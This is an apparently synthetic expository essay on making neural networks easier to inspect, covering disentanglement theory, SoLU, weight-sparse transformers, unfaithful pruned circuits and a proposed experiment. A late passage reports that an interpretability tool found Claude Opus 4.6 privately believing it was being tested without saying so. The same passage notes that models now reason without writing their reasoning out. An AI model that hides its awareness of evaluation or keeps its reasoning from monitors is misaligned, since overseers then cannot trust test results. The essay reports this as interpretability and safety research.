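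Tying concepts to single units also helped simple models limited to a few inputs. When a model predicted five steps ahead using only one unit per output, R² rose from 0.74 to 0.81. On a version of Shapes3D with Gaussian factors, the correlation with paired factors rose from 0.64 to 0.92.

The method scales fairly well in simulation. With 2,048 factors the correlation was 0.82, compared with the roughly 0.09 that a random mixture would score. The main practical requirement is that each local regression use more neighbours than the embedding has units.

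Photographs are a harder case than the rendered scenes, where each factor had its own region. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, so across a large collection "dog" affects every pixel, as do most other concepts. These concepts would then have identical sets of affected pixels, and the theorem would not apply. The practical version of DSReg might still work on photographs, because it handles one neighbourhood at a time and any one dog covers only some of the pixels. Zheng and colleagues tested only simulated and rendered data, and they suggest that real factors may never have identical sets.

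Like LeJEPA, the theorem also assumes Gaussian factors, which is a poor fit for concepts that are absent from most images. Within these limits, DSReg addresses the rotation problem most directly, and it doesn't reduce accuracy because a rotation loses no information. In principle, it could also be applied after VICReg, because VICReg's ideal solution under the same assumptions is also a rotation of the factors.

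### Enough units or sparse enough concepts

All of these methods face a further limit when concepts outnumber units. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyzes both this case and the case where there are enough units. Its theorems concern classifiers trained with labels, so they don't carry over directly to self-supervised training, but a redundancy objective could also use the constraints it adds.

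The analysis assumes that the probability of each label depends on the true factors z through a table of weights W, which uses n′ independent directions. If the network has at least n′ units, the part of its activations that affects the best possible predictions is a linear function of the factors. With fewer units, the best activations generally distort the factors nonlinearly, so a linear probe can't recover them all.

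Zhou and Klindt prove that, among the networks that classify best, the one with the lowest average squared activation encodes exactly one factor in each unit. The proof requires a unit for every factor, non-negative activations and a fixed amount of variation within classes. The factors must also be non-negative and, within each class, independent with exponential distributions.

Mixing non-negative factors raises a unit's mean activity, and a penalty on squared activity discourages that. If two independent non-negative factors each have mean 1 and variance 1, a unit that copies one of them has an average square of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that outputs (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average square is 1 + 2 = 3.

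The same penalty might close VICReg's loophole. In the dog example, if outputs are shifted to be non-negative, a clean unit outputs 0 or 2, with an average square of 2, while a mixed unit outputs 0, √2 or 2√2, with an average square of 3. Adding a ReLU and a small penalty on squared outputs would therefore favour the clean code. This reasoning comes from a two-concept example and would need testing on images.

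Zhou and Klindt's simulations with five factors suggest that such a penalty matters in practice. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so indirectly discourages large activations. Without it, only three of ten networks with a ReLU output reached a correlation of 0.90 with their paired factors within a million training steps. With the strongest weight decay, all ten did, and their median correlation was 0.987. Even a network without a ReLU output reached 0.968 at that setting.

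The result is sensitive to the assumption that factors are non-negative. When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each factor's value with 10% probability, the correlation fell from 0.994 to 0.770. "Contains a dog" fits the assumption, since a dog is either absent or present to some degree, but a factor such as left–right position doesn't fit naturally.

The second way to recover individual factors applies when there are more factors than dimensions that the labels depend on. Suppose at most k factors are active at once, and any 2k of the factors' directions are linearly independent. Different combinations of at most k factors then produce different activations, so a decoder can recover the active factors by finding the sparsest combination that produces the observed activations. The pentagon satisfies this condition for k = 1, because any two of its five directions are independent.

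Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 factors in eight units. A sparse decoder given the directions recovered the factors almost perfectly with up to three active at once, while a linear decoder explained about half of their variance. Sparse dictionary learning, which must learn the directions, as a sparse autoencoder does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with one active factor and did notably worse with more.

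A network can represent more concepts than it has units, but its units are then harder to read. With enough units, each concept can have its own, and a person can inspect the network directly. Otherwise, inspection depends on the concepts being sparse and on a second model finding their directions. Redundancy objectives don't determine which outcome occurs, since units can be uncorrelated in both.

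The paper's evidence from real networks is indirect. Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if clean units track real properties of the data, similar units should appear in other networks. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically and compared units across four vision networks, including the self-supervised DINOv2. In all twelve comparisons, more interpretable units had closer matches in the other network. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the trend was weak and not statistically significant. None of the networks was trained with a redundancy objective, and networks might also share units for other reasons, such as similar architectures.

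### Comparing the methods

None of these papers reports a test in which people interpret single units. One could apply the image-choice test of Zimmermann and colleagues to SimCLR embeddings with and without a ReLU, using images that activate each unit only moderately. Unless stated otherwise, "cost" in the table is the change in the encoder's probe accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset.

| Method | Ambiguity left | Main assumptions | Accuracy cost | Evidence that people can read the units |
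|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA alone | Any rotation | Gaussian factors that all change equally between views | Baseline | None |
| SimCLR with ReLU | Order and scale of units | A unit for each group of images, and an image unique to each group | Between a gain of 0.7 points and a loss of 0.9 | A unit's top images usually share a class; no test with people |
| Rectified LpJEPA | Any rotation before the ReLU, if factors and noise are Gaussian | No guarantee of recovering factors | None at moderate sparsity; 2 to 3 points at extreme sparsity | None for single units |
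| LeJEPA with DSReg | Order and sign of units | As for LeJEPA, plus distinct sets of affected inputs and no cancellation | None, because it only rotates the embedding | Units match known factors in rendered scenes; no test with people |
| Classifier with low activity | Order and scale of units | Non-negative factors and a unit for each | Not measured on images | Units match known factors in simulations; no test with people |

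## Training language models to be easier to inspect

The vision methods in that table still lack a test in which people read single units. Researchers ran such a test on language models in 2022, as part of an attempt to build models that are easier to inspect. "Easier to inspect" can mean at least four things, and a model may improve on one without improving on the others:

1. Naming: saying what a unit responds to, well enough to predict its activity on new text.
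2. Circuit finding: isolating the few units and connections that perform a task, which together are called a circuit.
3. Forecasting interventions: predicting how the output will change if someone silences a unit or alters the input.
4. Detection: discovering an unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that change it and watch the result. Units are usually named by observation, so even a convincing name needs an intervention to show that the network uses the unit as the name suggests.

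### Letting large activations suppress small ones

A language model of the transformer type alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and MLP layers process each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector for each token, and add their results to it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the activation function of the MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each unit's input by its share of a softmax:

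SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer of eight units, a feature could lie on one unit, as (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), or spread over four, as (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU shortens the first to 3.5 and the second to 0.9, so the network loses most of a feature that it spreads out. A correlation penalty does not favor single units in this way.

With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's output to a fixed length, closed this gap when added after SoLU. With it, models of up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters matched standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

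To test whether units could be named, evaluators from the research team judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. They had one or two minutes to look at text that strongly activated the unit and find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of units that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, an increase of about one standard error. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the original and SoLU models, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

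The normalisation may also have reintroduced superposition. In the eight-unit example, it scales both outputs to the same length, which undoes the suppression of the spread-out feature. The suppression survives only when a feature on a single unit is active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that their models have two tiers of features, one aligned with units and one hidden in small activations. They examined about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to the words "left" and "right". The unit's weak activations included far more unrelated text after normalisation than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to name and others harder to see.

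In a note added after publication, the team says it has become more pessimistic about the naming test. Strong activations show only whether a unit has one meaning when it is very active, which turned out to be a poor guide to its behaviour in general, especially when a design favours clean large activations. The label "indoor dog" for the mixed unit u was wrong for the same reason. The team's later work used sparse autoencoders and examined the full range of activations.

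Later in 2022, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger studied the problem in networks small enough for them to know every feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, they found that networks with the same loss can differ in how monosemantic they are, depending on which minimum training reaches. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, and the researchers used this to produce highly monosemantic networks. A negative bias keeps a unit from responding to weak inputs. For example, with a bias of −0.4, a unit with weight 1 on one feature and 0.3 on another doesn't respond to the second feature when it appears alone at full strength. Giving the network more units also helped, but took more compute.

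Later work supports both findings but does not show that the bias method works in a full language model. Lecomte and colleagues' account of accidental sharing also implies that units can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to represent each concept separately. The most developed attempt to train readable language models relies on making them very wide.

### Setting most weights to zero

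In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to predict Python code while limiting the connections between units. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually lowered the number until, in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand was non-zero. They also constrained the activations, but more mildly, keeping about a quarter non-zero.

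This constraint favours particular axes, as DSReg does, but it acts through the connections between units. Suppose two concepts each feed a different unit in the next layer. This takes two weights if each concept has its own unit, but four if the units mix the concepts, because each downstream unit then needs both inputs.

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then used pruning to look for the smallest set of units that could do each task to a fixed standard, with every other unit frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that were equally good at predicting code overall. Silencing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that those units were necessary.

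The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (units, or the points where layers read from and write to the residual stream) and 9 connections. One MLP unit detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes, but not all, had exactly one meaning on ordinary training text.

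Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists did mislead it, and they also misled dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible name for the circuit, but the researchers interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

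Making a model sparser at a fixed size lowers its ability and shrinks its circuits. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights raises its ability and also shrinks its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the size limit and the much greater compute needed for training as unsolved problems.

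Follow-up work studies single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models. A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated process that uses a language model to test explanations on the full range of training text. This is harder than testing them on the 20 tasks, because a weight can have one role in closing strings and another elsewhere.

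Other follow-up work tries to avoid the cost of sparse training. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that people could study the sparse model in place of the dense one. They describe these results as preliminary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for circuits in dense pretrained models directly. (They are a different group from the Yan and colleagues who developed DecPO.)

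### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small, readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiment on three tasks in ordinary English. On two of them, the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

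The replication then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when Leo went home," the circuit had to output "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A normal language model would not do this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a new mechanism out of the model's parts.

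Pruning can also select the wrong mechanism for a real task. In one test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The two people had different genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model chose correctly in 81% of sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required standard, but many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences. Some units also changed meaning once pruning had removed the rest of the network.

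These results are stronger evidence against circuit size as a measure than against sparse weights. The replication silenced units by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task took around 100 nodes. A commenter on the replication proposed silencing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant units. A circuit would then fail if it worked only because the silenced units' effects happened to cancel out.

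### Leaving training alone

The alternative is to train models in the usual way and analyse them afterwards. Sparse autoencoders can then find features that people can name, but even an easily named feature may have a large circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024) point out that a typical sparse autoencoder feature combines a very large number of MLP units, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing its causes can produce a circuit too large to analyse. They instead trained a transcoder, a wider, sparsely active substitute for a whole MLP layer.

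More recent work suggests that such substitutes may not be needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP units of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. This would be surprising if ordinary training spread each concept over thousands of units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped discover the polysemantic units in InceptionV1, now attributes them to flaws in the architecture and weak tools rather than superposition. With standard architectural improvements and no change in size or data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4%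 are not yet understood.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job, the same choices that undermined the SoLU test. The toy-model results still show that superposition can occur, but not how common it is in large models. If the estimates hold up, a penalty designed to separate concepts would have less to fix. The estimates would also be good evidence that training choices matter, because they would mean that network designers made networks more readable while trying only to make them learn better.

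The most developed tools for detection don't use units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second rebuilds the vector from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

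Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of papers from May and June, the tool's descriptions mentioned such a belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven evaluations, the model's own output never mentioned it. The descriptions also mentioned this belief 4% of the time in ordinary use, where it would be a false alarm, so the weakest results are close to noise. The tool also helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. Training rewards the tool for accurate reconstruction but not directly for true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

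A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

All of these tools can learn to undo a rotation of the activations, so aligning concepts with individual units would make little difference to them. A redundancy objective would help them only if it changed which concepts the model represents or how much those concepts interfere with each other.

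Two of the largest research groups have moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable components, but now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Lindsey considers translating activations into text tractable and reports that such tools support monitors already in use, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a similar change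 at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These decisions reflect what is useful on current models in the short term. They do not test whether different training would make inspection easier, and they leave fewer people working on that question.

### Objections to training for readability

One objection is that training can improve a penalised measure while moving concepts somewhere the measure doesn't cover. With SoLU, for example, concepts can move into small activations, and a projector can decorrelate its output while leaving the encoder largely unchanged. Transformers give concepts more places to move because the residual stream carries information past any single layer. If a penalty applies only to layer 10, the model can do the computation it discourages in layers 9 and 11. The best reply is to keep some measures out of training and apply them to neighbouring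 layers and weak activations as well as the penalised units.

Even if every unit in a layer has a clear name, the computation may remain obscure. Elhage and colleagues note that a model like GPT-3 has millions of units, and that naming them all would not give anyone an overall picture. Naming four million units at a minute and a half each would take 100,000 hours. Automation can save people that time, but it doesn't provide the overall picture. A reader of the post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* asked how the method could scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two MLP units and two attention channels. Sparse weights at least address the right problem, since they limit how many connections someone has to follow.

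Training models to be easier to inspect may also reduce capability more as they get larger. SoLU without normalisation hurt larger models more, and at 64 layers SoLU made neurons only slightly easier to name. Weight-sparse models improve with width, but nobody has shown that the improvement continues at the scale of current commercial models.

A correlation penalty would take much less computation than training with sparse weights. For a layer of d units and N tokens, computing all the correlations takes about Nd² multiplications, as many as passing the tokens through one extra d × d matrix, and a sample of the tokens would be enough. Batches would also be large enough to estimate the correlations, since a language model often trains on over a million tokens at a time, far more than a layer has units. How much the penalty would reduce the model's capability is unknown.

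### What a redundancy objective could add

Decorrelation doesn't determine how a representation is rotated, so we shouldn't expect it to make each unit correspond to a concept we can name. But a correlation penalty could still help with circuit analysis and interventions by discouraging units from duplicating each other.

Redundant copies of a component make a network harder to inspect. In the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues removed apparently redundant components by hand and rescaled the others to compensate. They warn that merging components in this way can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here. Copies also make interventions less reliable. If two units carry the same signal and the next layer responds to either, silencing one changes nothing, and an inspector could wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't matter.

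The penalty might work best with sparse weights, though nobody appears to have tried this. In a dense model, two units that represent the same concept can become uncorrelated by mixing in other concepts, which makes them harder to read than before. In a weight-sparse model, mixing requires extra connections, so having one of the units represent something else would often take fewer connections.

The penalty might also break up useful units. In the string circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another indicates whether they are single or double. If quotation marks are rare and 80% of them are double, the two units have a correlation of about 0.6, so the penalty would discourage the most readable circuit that Gao and colleagues found. The network could instead use one unit for single marks and one for double marks, which would be almost uncorrelated and just as easy to name. For concepts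 that do occur together, like "boat" and "water", the alternative may be two units that each mix both concepts.

### An experiment to settle the question

A useful experiment would train models on the same data in the same order, with the same architecture and set of starting weights, and vary only the penalty and where it applies. Each model would train until it reached the same loss on new text, because a model that had learned less might look simpler for that reason alone.

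A first experiment would only need to compare models trained with no penalty, a correlation penalty, or a penalty on total activity. The activity penalty would show whether sparser activity explains any benefit of the correlation penalty. Each penalty would apply either to the MLP units of a middle layer or to the residual stream at the same depth, giving five kinds of model. Training each kind with dense and with sparse weights, from five sets of starting weights, would take 50 runs, which is feasible for small models.

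| Task | Score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | How well a unit's description predicts its activity on new text, including weak activity | The same layer after a random rotation |
| Circuit finding | Connections needed for a fixed accuracy while random subsets of the other units are silenced | A nonsense task |
| Forecasting interventions | Match between the predicted and actual change in output | Forecasts from the text alone |
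| Detection | Share of deliberately planted behaviours that inspectors find in a fixed time | Models with nothing planted |

Inspectors would not know which model they were inspecting. For detection, some would work only with units and others with a sparse autoencoder or a text description of the activations, because a penalty that helps the first group might not help the second.

If the rotation argument is right, the correlation penalty will not make residual-stream units easier to name in dense models. The result could differ in the MLP layers because of their nonlinearity. If the penalty mainly removes copies, circuits should shrink and forecasts should improve, but names should not improve relative to the rotated layer. If the penalised layer becomes easier to read and its neighbours become harder, the penalty has probably moved concepts between layers.

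The naming test would need about 370 units from each kind of model, compared with 60 in the SoLU study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in the share of units with a good name. It would need more if units from the same training run tend to resemble each other. Any benefit would then need checking in a much larger model, because SoLU's gain shrank as models got larger.
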